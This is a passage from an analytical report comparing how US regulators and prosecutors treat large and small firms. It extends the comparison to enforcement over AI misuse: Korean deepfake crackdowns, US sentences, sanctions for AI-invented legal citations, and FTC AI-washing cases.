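For Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018), Velikonja examined all 1,620 SEC settlements from fiscal 2008 to 2017 and found 762 that would have triggered an automatic disqualification. The SEC granted waivers in 197 of them (26%), mostly to large firms. Nearly all of the other 565 settlements involved smaller firms. JPMorgan Chase settled seven such cases for a total of $2.26 billion and received a waiver in each.

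These numbers do not include any small firms the SEC refused, because it publishes only the waivers it grants. A small firm with no plans to raise money would also have had little reason to ask for one. Some of the privileges are less valuable than they sound. Velikonja told Roll Call that a company that loses its fast track for selling securities can still raise as much money as it wants, and fairly quickly. A five-year exclusion from private markets is a much heavier penalty.

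### Large employers

Whether size protects a company may depend on how researchers measure it. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Heese, 2014) compared public companies that the SEC had sanctioned over misstated accounts between 1982 and 2012 with those it had not. Of the 11,400 companies in the sample, 306 had been sanctioned. The sample excluded the financial industry, so it did not cover brokerages like those Gadinis studied.

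Other things being equal, companies with more assets were more likely to face an SEC action, while companies with more employees were less likely. Heese also matched companies in the top quarter by number of employees to companies with fewer employees but similar assets, accounting quality and political donations. The SEC took action in 0.5% of company-years for the large employers and 1.3% for the smaller ones.

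The large employers' accounts were worse on several measures, so cleaner accounts do not explain the gap. The pattern also held among companies that shareholders had already sued. SEC staff sent large employers fewer comment letters, which raise questions about a company's filings and can lead to an investigation. Any lighter treatment may therefore begin before anyone opens a case.

The matched comparison included only 152 company-years with a sanctioned misstatement, and Heese calculated that a moderately strong factor missing from the data could account for the result.

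If the same pattern held for AI, it would protect some institutions much more than others. A leading developer can be worth a great deal but employ relatively few people, while a retailer that screens job applicants with software may employ hundreds of thousands, so officials would have more reason to worry about damaging the retailer.

The advantage of size can also change. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* describes a study of companies above the median market value, which found that the SEC became tougher on them after Congress tightened accounting law in 2002. In the researchers' model, differences in enforcement would have shrunk by 75% if the SEC had weighed the harm from misreporting against the cost of pursuing it in the same way for every company.

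The differences may have had some benefit. In the same model, giving every company the same penalty schedule raised enforcement costs and barely reduced misreporting.

### Small brokers' complaints

Executives of small brokerages have long said that regulators pick on them because they cannot afford to fight. Their main regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry runs under federal supervision. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026) reports a law firm's finding that FINRA filed 103 formal actions against small firms in 2025, 27% more than in 2024. Actions against large firms fell by more than 30%.

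The law firm also calculated that actions against small firms had risen more than 90% since 2020. FINRA disputed this, saying the increase was much smaller.

Whether 103 actions against small firms is too many depends on whether one compares firms or representatives. There are more than 2,900 small firms and about 150 large ones, so FINRA would have needed only five or six actions against large firms to match the rate per firm. But Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* reports that large firms have 83.7% of the industry's registered representatives, while small firms have only about 8%. To match the rate per representative, FINRA would have needed more than 1,000 actions against large firms, but it took only about 425 formal actions in total in 2025.

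Neither benchmark measures misconduct, and a single failure at a large firm can affect far more customers than one at a small firm. FINRA's *Key Statistics* also cautions that counts of formal actions exclude the many investigations FINRA closes informally or without action. If large firms are better at negotiating informal outcomes, the published figures would understate their advantage.

### Which organisations courts convict

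Federal convictions of organisations fell from 304 in fiscal 2000 to 80 in fiscal 2024, the fewest in three decades, according to *Federal Data Shows Steep DOJ Enforcement Drop in Fiscal Year 2024* (Claypool, 2025), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* shows a partial recovery to 110 in fiscal 2025, close to the 113 of fiscal 2023.

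Most convicted organisations are small. Claypool reports that about 70% of those convicted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and about 6% had 1,000 or more. In fiscal 2025 the shares were 66% and 19%, so large organisations made up an unusually large part of the total. Only 7% of the organisations were publicly traded.

The great majority of US employers have fewer than 50 workers, so the high share of small firms is not by itself a sign of bias. Firms with 1,000 or more employees are heavily over-represented relative to their number, but they also have far more people who could commit a crime on their behalf, and they can do far more harm.

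Conviction counts also do not show how large the biggest penalties are. The median fine in fiscal 2025 was $500,000, but the average was $38.3 million. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, six money-laundering fines made up more than half of the $3 billion total.

In 62% of the cases in which a company was convicted, prosecutors separately indicted at least one related person. Just over half of the people charged were not high-level officials, a group that can include outsiders who never worked for the organisation. Owners made up another 23%, which fits a caseload of small businesses.

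### Deals that avoid a conviction

The conviction figures leave out companies that reach a *deferred prosecution agreement*. Prosecutors file a charge but suspend it, and the company normally admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises to improve its controls. If the company keeps its promises, prosecutors drop the charge. In a *non-prosecution agreement*, they do not file the charge. They can also issue a *declination*, a decision not to prosecute, sometimes on condition that the company gives up its profits from the crime.

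Prosecutors resolved two corporate bribery cases differently in 2025. Liberty Mutual's Indian subsidiary paid about $1.5 million to officials at state-owned banks. The insurer reported this itself and cooperated, and prosecutors declined to charge it once it agreed to give up about $4.7 million. TIGO Guatemala, a telephone company, bribed legislators for years. Its parent had also reported the bribery, but the payments continued afterwards and some of the cash came from drug trafficking. TIGO had to accept a two-year deferred prosecution agreement and pay $118 million.

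Large companies receive most of these deals, according to Claypool. The recipients in fiscal 2024 included Morgan Stanley and eBay, whose employees had harassed a Boston couple for criticising the company online. *Fraud Section Year In Review 2025*, from the Justice Department section that handles major fraud and foreign bribery, shows a similar pattern. It lists 39 active corporate cases with reporting obligations, and 26 of them, or two-thirds, involved publicly traded companies. By comparison, 7% of the organisations that courts sentenced were publicly traded.

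This comparison partly reflects the kind of crime each group commits. Multinationals are more likely to bribe foreign officials, while small contractors are more likely to dump waste. To show that size itself leads to a better deal, a researcher would have to compare large and small companies that committed similar crimes and cooperated to the same degree.

Settlements explain only part of the fall in convictions. Claypool's totals cover the four fiscal years of each presidential term.

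| Presidential term | Convictions | Deferred and non-prosecution agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, second | 1,001 | 6 | 1,007 |
| Obama, second | 647 | 182 | 829 |
| Trump, first | 442 | 137 | 579 |
| Biden | 382 | 74 | 456 |

Between Clinton's second term and Obama's, convictions fell by 354 and agreements rose by 176, so the agreements could account for about half of the decline. Convictions and agreements both fell after that, and by Biden's term federal prosecutors were resolving fewer than half as many corporate cases, with the two combined, as under Clinton.

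### The 2025 policy of putting individuals first

In 2025 the Justice Department changed how it deals with corporate crime. On 12 May Galeotti told the criminal division's prosecutors that "not all corporate misconduct warrants federal criminal prosecution". According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the department will now decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances, whereas previously there was only a presumption that it would decline. Officials have also signalled that they would rather prosecute employees than companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site.

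An April 2025 memorandum on cryptocurrency could matter more for AI. Under it, prosecutors will pursue people who use digital assets for fraud or trafficking but "will not pursue actions against the platforms" those criminals use. Galeotti's later assurance about people who merely write code drew the same distinction. The memorandum doesn't govern AI cases, but prosecutors who took the same approach to AI would charge the user and not the developer.

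Prioritizing cases against individuals could in principle address Rakoff and Gadinis's complaint about actions brought only against companies, but the early results are mixed. The Fraud Section charged 265 people in 2025, over 10% more than the year before, and 194 of them were in health-care cases. It also indicted three companies, its first corporate indictments in more than 15 years.

Cases closer to Wall Street declined. *Trends in White-Collar Crime 2025* (Hinton and Huffman, 2026) counted 51 financial fraud cases brought by the Fraud Section and federal prosecutors in Manhattan in 2025, the fewest in ten years and well below the average of 73. Prosecutions of individuals connected to corporate bribery and market-fraud cases have also dropped markedly since 2019. The unit responsible for market fraud had about a third fewer prosecutors for traditional financial cases, and the FBI had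 moved agents away from white-collar crime.

The Journal reported that prosecutors charged neither the companies nor anyone who worked for them in the recent cases of Alibaba, EagleBank and Abbott Laboratories, even though prosecutors thought that executives or managers had been involved. Boeing had been due to plead guilty to misleading air-safety regulators, but in 2025 it received a non-prosecution agreement and paid a $243 million fine. These cases show that prosecutors can spare a company without charging the people who ran it, but they are selected examples and don't show how often that happens.

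### Why the counts disagree

Public Citizen says enforcement against corporations is collapsing. The law firm Gibson Dunn, which negotiates settlements for companies, found that total resolutions in 2025 "did not dramatically depart from prior years". Both have an interest in how readers see the trend, but much of their disagreement comes from counting different things.

| Source | Count | What it includes |
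|---|---|---|
| U.S. Sentencing Commission | 113 in fiscal 2023, 80 in 2024, 110 in 2025 | Organisations that courts sentenced in the year to September |
| Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) | 83 in 2023, 104 in 2024, 74 in 2025 | Publicly announced guilty pleas, deferred and non-prosecution agreements, and declinations |
| Paul Weiss | 34 in 2025 | The same types of outcome, from its own review of public records |
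| Department of Justice, Fraud Section | 15 in 2025 | One office's settlements, declinations and indictments |

Public Citizen adds deferred and non-prosecution agreements to the Sentencing Commission's count of convictions. Its total fell by 24%, from 127 in fiscal 2023 to 97 in fiscal 2024. Gibson Dunn's count rose by 25% over almost the same period.

Timing may explain the difference between the two counts. Gibson Dunn counts a guilty plea in the year it becomes public, while the Commission counts it at sentencing, which can be months later. The 104 deals of 2024 may therefore have contributed to the recovery in the Commission's figures for fiscal 2025. If so, the drop to 74 deals in 2025 should show up in its figures for fiscal 2026.

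The two law firms also disagree on the number of deferred and non-prosecution agreements in 2025. Gibson Dunn lists 14, and Paul Weiss lists eight. Such differences make the newest figures hard to interpret. The Journal reported that 12 companies had pleaded guilty in 2026 by mid-July. That is about the same pace as the 21 pleas Paul Weiss found for all of 2025, but far below the pace of more than 50 a year implied by Gibson Dunn's total.

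The Fraud Section's figure is small because most corporate cases go through local US attorneys' offices. Hinton and Huffman argue that even this figure overstates the section's activity. They exclude indictments, which are not yet resolved, and count 12 outcomes, slightly fewer than in 2024. Half came from health units that had recorded nothing comparable in the previous five years. Excluding declinations, the section reached one foreign-bribery settlement in 2025, compared with an earlier average of five a year.

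These tallies exclude investigations that officials abandoned. Public Citizen tracks those separately and says that the second Trump administration has cancelled or frozen enforcement against more than 170 companies. That number covers both civil and criminal matters, so it cannot be compared with the number of convictions.

### What could explain the advantage

Gadinis found that the SEC more often punished the firm and spared its employees when the firm was big. Defenders of lenient treatment say large firms have better compliance, and J.W. Verret, a law professor quoted by Roll Call, gives this as the reason they receive most of the waivers. But if a bank has good controls and a few employees evade them, the natural response is to punish those employees and spare the bank, the opposite of what Gadinis found.

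Gadinis also compared cases in which managers had failed to supervise their staff, where any difference in compliance should be easiest to see. The violations at big and small firms were "virtually indistinguishable". Good controls may well reduce the number of cases against large firms by preventing violations, but they don't explain well why the SEC treats individual employees of those firms more gently once it has found a similar violation.

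The difficulty of proving a case is a stronger explanation. Dozens of people may have contributed to a decision at a large bank, and if the SEC settles with the bank, it doesn't have to show which of them was responsible. Gadinis's August 2009 draft of *The SEC and the Financial Industry* considers whether limited resources weaken the agency's bargaining position against big firms. In the January draft, the gap remained in cases where both large and small firms had probably hired outside lawyers, so better lawyers probably don't fully explain it.

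We can't tell from these data whether the SEC had weak evidence against executives or was reluctant to use strong evidence. When it charged only the company, it may have had nothing against a senior executive, or it may have had damaging emails and settled anyway. Only the agency's internal files could show which.

Officials have openly said they worry about employees. In 2014 Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said that prosecutors should "of course" consider the wider consequences of indicting a company. Robert Khuzami, a former SEC enforcement director, cited the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose employees lost their jobs when it collapsed after the government pursued it. Heese's results fit this concern, because having more employees protected companies and having more assets did not. Concern for employees cannot explain why brokers at big firms received fewer bans, since banning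 one broker does not put the others out of work.

Concern for workers and political pressure could both lead to fewer cases against large employers, but only political pressure gives officials a reason to consider where those workers vote. *The Political Influence of Voters' Interests on SEC Enforcement* (Heese, 2019) found that large employers were less likely to face SEC action during presidential elections if they were based in politically important states. They also fared better in high-unemployment districts whose member of Congress sat on a committee overseeing the SEC. The earlier working paper controlled for companies' political donations, so these probably do not explain the whole pattern.

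The evidence for the election result is indirect. In the working paper, Heese dated each case by when the company misstated its accounts, because the SEC usually keeps the start of an investigation secret. The test therefore assumes that an investigation the SEC avoids in an election year would have uncovered misconduct from that year. It also cannot show whether any politician asked for leniency or officials simply anticipated what politicians wanted.

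The last possibility is that officials go easy on firms that might later hire them. In the January 2009 draft, Gadinis found that big firms headquartered in desirable locations received lighter sanctions than big firms elsewhere, but called the support for this explanation tentative. Firms in those places may also differ in other ways. Officials could instead impress a future employer by winning a difficult case against a large opponent.

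This explanation would be easier to test if the SEC named the officials who negotiate its administrative settlements, as the 2012 article recommended. The names of its lawyers are public when it sues in court, but its announcements of these settlements leave out the negotiators. With those names, researchers could check whether officials who later went to work for large firms, or for the law firms that represent them, had agreed to milder terms than their colleagues.

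## Individuals punished for misusing AI

Two kinds of AI misuse have already produced enough enforcement cases to count: fake sexual images, and court papers that cite cases an AI invented.

### South Korea's crackdown

The largest record comes from South Korea. In August 2024 the public learned that members of chat rooms on Telegram, a messaging app, were sharing fake sexual images of people they knew. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025) reports that complaints to police about sexual deepfakes rose from 180 in 2023 to 964 in 2024.

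Legislators changed the law within two months. Until then, prosecutors had to prove that the person who made a sexual deepfake meant to distribute it. The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* explains that the October 2024 amendment removed this requirement and made it a crime to possess or view such images. Since June 2025, police have been able to work undercover in cases with adult victims, as they already could in cases with child victims.

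Police then ran a crackdown from November 2024 to October 2025 and caught 3,557 suspects, 48% more than in the year before. The Korea Herald reports that 47.6% of them were teenagers. These figures cover all online sex crimes, including secret filming, so many of the suspects had not used AI.

Police published two totals for deepfakes, which news reports often confuse. The first, 1,553, counts reported offences under the law on fake sexual images. The second, 1,827, also includes child abuse material made or altered with deepfake tools, which falls under a different law, according to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). Police solved 1,462 of the 1,827 and caught 1,438 suspects, about 62% of them teenagers. Deepfake suspects were about 40% of everyone caught in the crackdown.

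The age figures do not quite add up either. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* counts 1,761 teenagers, but that would be 47.6% of about 3,700 people, not of 3,557. Police probably counted some suspects more than once when they sorted them by age. They seem to have done the same in the next crackdown. The interim results in NewsTomato's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026) list 1,506 suspects, but the age groups add up to 1,541. The effect is small, since teenagers would be 49.5% of the 3,557 suspects even if all 1,761 were different people.

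The results of the second crackdown, which ended on 31 October 2026, come from *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026) and *사이버성폭력 피의자 절반 가까이가 10대…딥페이크는 60% 육박* (성, 2026).

| | November 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Online sex offences reported | 4,413 | 4,411 |
| Suspects caught | 3,557 | 3,430 |
| Suspects held in custody | 221 | 148 |
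| Teenagers among all suspects | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Offences under the law on fake sexual images | 1,553 | 1,168 |
| Teenagers among deepfake suspects | 61.8% | 59.5% |

Deepfake offences fell by about a quarter. Police reported a similar drop, from 1,603 to 1,176, for January to October alone. Both numbers are higher than the totals for the longer crackdown periods, so police must have counted them differently. Police attribute the decline to heavier penalties and the government's wider response. Some offenders may also have moved to apps where police are less likely to find them.

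Police held only about one in twenty of the suspects in custody, though English-language reports often describe them all as "arrested". A suspect may also never be convicted, and many are too young for an ordinary criminal sentence. After catching eight middle-school boys who had made fake sexual images of ten girls at their school, police sent four to prosecutors and the four under 14 to juvenile court, according to 서울신문's *같은 학교 여학생 사진으로 음란물 제작…중학생 8명 송치* (2026). In another case, police referred a high-school student to prosecutors and a school committee ordered the student to change schools, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content*.

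Prosecutors can also be lenient with adults the first time. In September 2026, police arrested a Seoul police officer who allegedly made more than 400 sexual deepfakes of acquaintances, according to *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026). *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰* (이데일리, 2026) reports that prosecutors had declined to indict him over a similar offence before the police force hired him.

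### The investigation of Telegram

At first the police also pursued the platform. In early September 2024 the national head of investigations announced that Seoul police had opened a preliminary investigation into Telegram itself on suspicion of abetting deepfake crimes, according to The Korea Times' *Police launch preliminary investigation into Telegram over deepfake sex crimes* (2024). The investigation had begun the week before, DW reported, and the official complained that Telegram had not answered earlier requests for account information. French police had arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August.

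Telegram soon began to cooperate. *Telegram increases cooperation with Korean police in criminal investigations* (Choi, 2025) reports that the company answered more than 95% of Korean police requests from October 2024 and had handed over more than 1,000 sets of user data by June 2025. With Telegram's help and an undercover operation, police caught 24 people, including a high-school student who had made and distributed deepfakes.

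Neither Choi's article nor 김's account of the 2026 results mentions any charge against Telegram. The pressure on the company seems to have led to more cases against its users. Korean police may deserve only part of the credit, because Choi traces Telegram's change of policy to Durov's detention in France. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), has since opened its own investigation into child abuse material on Telegram.

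Other foreign services are less helpful. Korean police sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received answers to about 58%, according to The Korea Times. Choi cites experts who expect offenders to move from Telegram to other encrypted apps.

### Why so many of the suspects are teenagers

Teenagers make up a far larger share of the suspects than of the population, probably in large part because so many of them commit the offence. The tools are cheap and easy to use, and photographs of classmates are easy to find. A Seoul police officer told the forum covered by The Korea Times that many young suspects treated the images as entertainment to share with friends.

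Teenagers may also be easier to catch. If a fake image circulates in a school, the victim can often guess who made it, and investigators have few suspects to consider. From the start of 2024 to late September, before the crackdown began, police caught 387 deepfake suspects. Four in five were teenagers, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). That share fell to about 62% in the first crackdown and 60% in the second.

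By the second crackdown, police were working much harder to find hidden offenders. They carried out 879 undercover operations, more than three times as many as in the first, and caught 877 people that way, about a quarter of all suspects. In another case, they arrested a man in his twenties who sold made-to-order deepfakes, then traced 112 of his customers. The falling share of teenagers suggests that the early figures exaggerated their role because they were the easiest offenders to find. The change in the law may also have reduced their share, since it allowed police to pursue buyers and viewers, who may be older.

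Reports from abroad played a smaller role than the forecast about users suggests. Between March and October 2026, reports from the US clearing house for child abuse reports and other foreign organisations led police to 70 suspects. These reports concerned only child abuse material, but they still produced far fewer suspects than undercover work.

How blameworthy suspects were mattered more after police found them. Police caught 38 people who ran illegal websites and held 16 of them (42%) in custody, compared with about 4% of the other suspects they caught. The gap is consistent with officials taking people who profited from the trade more seriously than a pupil who made one picture, although site operators may also have been more likely to flee or destroy evidence.

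Many offenders probably remain unknown. 백 and 박 report that the national support centre helped 1,807 victims of fake or edited sexual images in 2024, almost twice the number of complaints to police. One complaint can cover several victims, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but some of those victims may never have gone to the police.

### The first sentence under the Take It Down Act

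In the United States, federal prosecutors have publicised far fewer cases, with much longer sentences. On 8 September 2026 a judge sentenced James Strahler of Ohio to 15 years in prison. He was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act's ban on publishing intimate images without consent.

The sentence covered much more than deepfakes. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that Strahler sent women threats of sexual assault and real images of one of them undressing at home, as well as AI images. He also made sexual images of local boys and posted them online. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, his phone had more than 24 AI platforms on it.

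Strahler pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child abuse, and publishing digital forgeries. Publishing a forged image of an adult carries at most two years under the Act, so the other crimes probably account for most of the 15 years. The case is therefore a poor guide to the sentence for a single deepfake.

Two other federal defendants sentenced in 2026 had altered photographs of real children. The U.S. Department of Justice describes their cases in *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison* and *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026).

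| Defendant | Sentence | How the case began |
|---|---|---|
| James Strahler, Ohio | 15 years | A woman told local police about 31 calls and texts to her and her mother in nine days. After more women came forward, police brought in the FBI. |
| Austin Pittman, Ohio | 14 years | A child-protection task force received several tip-line reports about Pittman's account on Kik, a messaging app. |
| Jared Marsh, Utah | 5 years | A woman reported that Marsh had explicit photos of her without her consent. Police searched Marsh's phone and found about 20 altered photos of children. |

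Two of these investigations began with a complaint from a woman the defendant had wronged, and the third began with reports about a messaging account. None began with records held by an AI company. Marsh's altered images were discovered only because of a complaint about something else. Someone who makes such images at home and never contacts a victim or shares a file is much less likely to be caught.

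That person may also have a constitutional defence. According to Cole, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-made child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing the images. The ruling would not have helped Marsh, whose images showed real children.

Prosecutors also use older laws against AI fraud. In November 2026 a judge in Florida sentenced David Sanchez to 47 months for money laundering and identity theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), Sanchez posed as a popular online streamer, sent a cloned recording of the streamer's voice, and persuaded the organisers of a cryptocurrency project to hand over about $260,000.

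All four defendants had plainly done wrong, so their cases fit the argument from blame. They fit the forecast about easy cases equally well, because all four pleaded guilty and, in at least two cases, much of the evidence was on the defendant's own phone. Prosecutors also choose which cases to announce and may prefer the worst ones. Four press releases cannot show how many similar offenders they declined to charge.

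### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Chatbots sometimes make up court decisions, with plausible names and page numbers, and some people cite them in court papers without checking that they exist. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn studied 114 US cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a court or an opponent had found errors that a lawyer's use of AI had caused or probably caused. The cases came from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar.

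The cases involved 129 law firms and other offices. Of these, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms with two to 25 lawyers, so about 90% were solo or small practices. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

Those figures do not show that small practices make the mistake more often, because Pfefferkorn did not measure what share of all court papers they file. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices". The table shows how much the share of filings affects the comparison between small practices' error rate and everyone else's, using the study's 116 small practices and 13 other offices.

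| If solo and small practices file this share of lawyers' papers | Their error rate compared with everyone else's |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 3 times as high |
| 90% | About the same |
| 95% | About half as high |

Small practices may well make these errors at a higher rate, because a lawyer working alone has nobody to check a draft and may not be able to afford the best legal databases. But their errors may also be caught more often. In 56% of the cases the errors came from the plaintiff's side, and a solo lawyer who sues a large company will often face a defence firm with the staff to look up every citation.

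Some errors are also much easier to find than others. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that anyone can discover a nonexistent case by searching a database, while finding a misdescribed one requires reading the decision. When they tested an AI system that could search legal databases, it caught every invented case but only 18% of wrong page references. If lawyers at large firms tend to make subtler errors, lists of known errors will understate those lawyers' share.

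How much a person is at fault explains little about whether they appear in these lists. Pfefferkorn notes that many of the lawyers did not realise the tools could be wrong. The five lawyers who appeared more than once, including one with four cases in 30 days, are harder to excuse.

### When a large firm makes the mistake

Judges have not settled whether to punish a large firm or its lawyers. K&L Gates, one of the two largest firms in Pfefferkorn's sample, joined a smaller firm, Ellis George, in filing a brief with invented citations in a California insurance case. In May 2025 a court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 of the other side's costs but declined to penalise any individual lawyer.

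Two months later, by contrast, a federal judge in Alabama sanctioned individual lawyers but not their firm. Lawyers from Butler Snow, a firm with several hundred lawyers, had cited invented cases while defending the state's former prison commissioner. The judge publicly reprimanded three of them, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

The California outcome resembles the actions Gadinis found against only the company at big brokerages, because the firm paid and its lawyers' disciplinary records stayed clean. In Alabama, the lawyers took the blame for the firm's work. A solo practitioner has no firm to help pay or share the blame.

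### People without lawyers

Most of the people who file invented citations are not lawyers. The database Pfefferkorn used contained another 160 US cases involving people who represented themselves, 58% of the combined total. Liu and colleagues have since identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, and found that the numbers were still rising for both lawyers and people without one.

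Judges can also sanction people who represent themselves. In 2024 a Missouri appeals court ordered one such man to pay $10,000 towards his opponent's legal fees because only two of the 24 cases in his brief were real. Penalties may well rise, as a federal court in Indiana, quoted by Liu and colleagues, wrote in 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

Many unrepresented people now rely on free chatbots, and anyone can easily spot an invented case. These two facts explain the high share of unrepresented people better than blameworthiness does. If courts were targeting the most blameworthy people, they would find far more lawyers than laypeople, because lawyers have a professional duty to check their citations and the training to do it. Liu and colleagues add that courts' own guides for unrepresented people contain no warning about invented citations or the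 possible penalties. Many US decisions are available only through paid databases, so some of these people could not easily have checked the citations even if they had known to.

None of these sanctions fell on the companies whose tools invented the citations. The tool was identified in only 34 of the cases involving lawyers. It was ChatGPT in 18 of those, and a legal research product from Westlaw or LexisNexis in several others. A judge can penalise whoever signs a court filing, but the company that supplied the tool is not a party to the case. To hold the company responsible, a lawyer or regulator would have to bring a separate action, for example over its claims that its product did not invent citations.

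## Actions against companies that build or sell AI

Regulators can act against an AI company that exaggerates what its product does. In September 2024 the FTC announced five AI cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers. It agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits.

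### Mostly small companies and false claims

*AI washing* is regulators' term for false or exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI. Such claims can mislead investors as well as customers. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had overstated their use of AI. According to McDermott Will & Emery, the two firms paid a total of $400,000.

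The table sorts 16 matters that the FTC (13) and the SEC (three) have taken up since then. The sources are the agencies' documents, law firms' summaries, Bloomberg Government's *Rising AI-Related Sophisticated Crimes May Invite More DOJ Focus* (2025) and Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026).

| Target | False or exaggerated claims | Harm done through the product |
|---|---|---|
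| Small or medium-sized company, or its chief executive | 13 | 1 (Rytr, later withdrawn) |
| Large company | 1 (Cox Media Group) | 1 (Snap, referred to the Justice Department) |

Thirteen of the 16 therefore concern false claims by smaller sellers, and only one concerns harm done by a large company's system. The line between smaller and large companies is rough. Evolv, which makes weapons scanners for schools and stadiums, is publicly traded, but its revenue is a small fraction of Snap's. In five of the 13 cases, the defendants promised income, and AI was often just part of the sales pitch. Ascend Ecom, for example, charged people tens of thousands of dollars to set up online shops that AI would supposedly make profitable. The FTC put its customers' losses at $25 million or more.

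This list is incomplete, and sources disagree about the total. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026. *FTC Brings Dozen AI-Washing Enforcement Cases in 2025, Targeting Overstated AI Claims*, a press release carried in National Law Review, gives a total of 12 for 2025 alone. That total includes cases over unsupported promises of earnings from AI tools, so some of the difference may come from how each source treats schemes like Ascend's.

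In May 2026 the FTC accused Cox Media Group, a large broadcaster that also sells advertising services, of making false claims about AI to business customers. The proposed orders would bar the defendants from misrepresenting how they collect and use voice data and how precisely they can target an area, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### What the defendants paid

| Defendant | Allegation | Result | Money |
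|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Never tested its "robot lawyer" against human lawyers | Settlement | $193,000 |
| Evolv | Made unsupported claims about its weapons scanner | Settlement | None, but some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Growth Cave | Sold a business scheme with "AI software" that would do nearly all the work | Settlement and bans | $48.6 million, partly suspended |
| Air AI | Made false promises about earnings and refunds | Settlement and ban | $18 million, largely suspended |
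| Delphia and Global Predictions | Overstated their use of AI to clients | Settlements | $400,000 together |

The defendants agreed to the Growth Cave and Air AI judgments in settlements, without a trial. Air AI's operators could not afford their $18 million judgment. CFO Dive reports that they will pay $50,000, less than 0.3% of it. The bans on selling business opportunities probably matter more to them than the money. The FTC reported in September 2024 that federal courts had temporarily halted Ascend Ecom and a similar business, Ecommerce Empire Builders, and put both under the control of a receiver.

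False claims are comparatively easy to prove because the advertisement is public and the FTC only has to compare the claim with the evidence behind it. The FTC need not show that the seller meant to deceive anyone. For example, Workado advertised an AI-writing detector as 98% accurate, and the FTC alleged that its accuracy on general text was 53%. These cases fit Velikonja's finding that the SEC shifted towards violations that require no proof of intent.

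These cases fit the forecast about large institutions less well, since lawyers looking for a defendant who can pay would not choose Air AI. But they weren't trivial. Growth Cave's scheme cost consumers nearly $50 million, so an agency trying to reduce harm might also have pursued it.

Prosecutors have charged some executives personally. In January 2025 the former chief executive of MoviePass's parent company pleaded guilty to securities fraud and conspiracy after lying to investors about the company's AI. That April, prosecutors indicted the former head of Nate, a shopping app, for allegedly telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when people were secretly doing the work by hand. The SEC sued him too. Both cases fit the argument from blame, because the executives allegedly told the lies themselves. But both companies were far smaller than a leading AI developer, so the cases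 don't show how prosecutors would treat the head of one.

State officials have also pursued smaller AI companies over their claims. The Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over its statements about the accuracy and safety of the AI products it sells to hospitals. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery points out that the state acted against the supplier, not the four major hospitals that used its products.

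### The Rytr order

In one Operation AI Comply case, the FTC tried to hold a developer responsible for what its customers might do. Rytr sold a writing assistant with a feature that turned a few words from a subscriber into a detailed customer review, including claims the subscriber had never supplied. Some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews.

The FTC charged Rytr with giving its customers the means to deceive shoppers, and with unfairly offering a service that was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering any service for writing reviews. The commissioners voted 5–0 for the other four cases in the sweep but 3–2 for this one. Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025, voted no.

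The FTC cancelled its settlement with Rytr on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The settlement had been in force for about a year. The White House had told the FTC to review its past orders for any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the cancellation as the first result of that review.

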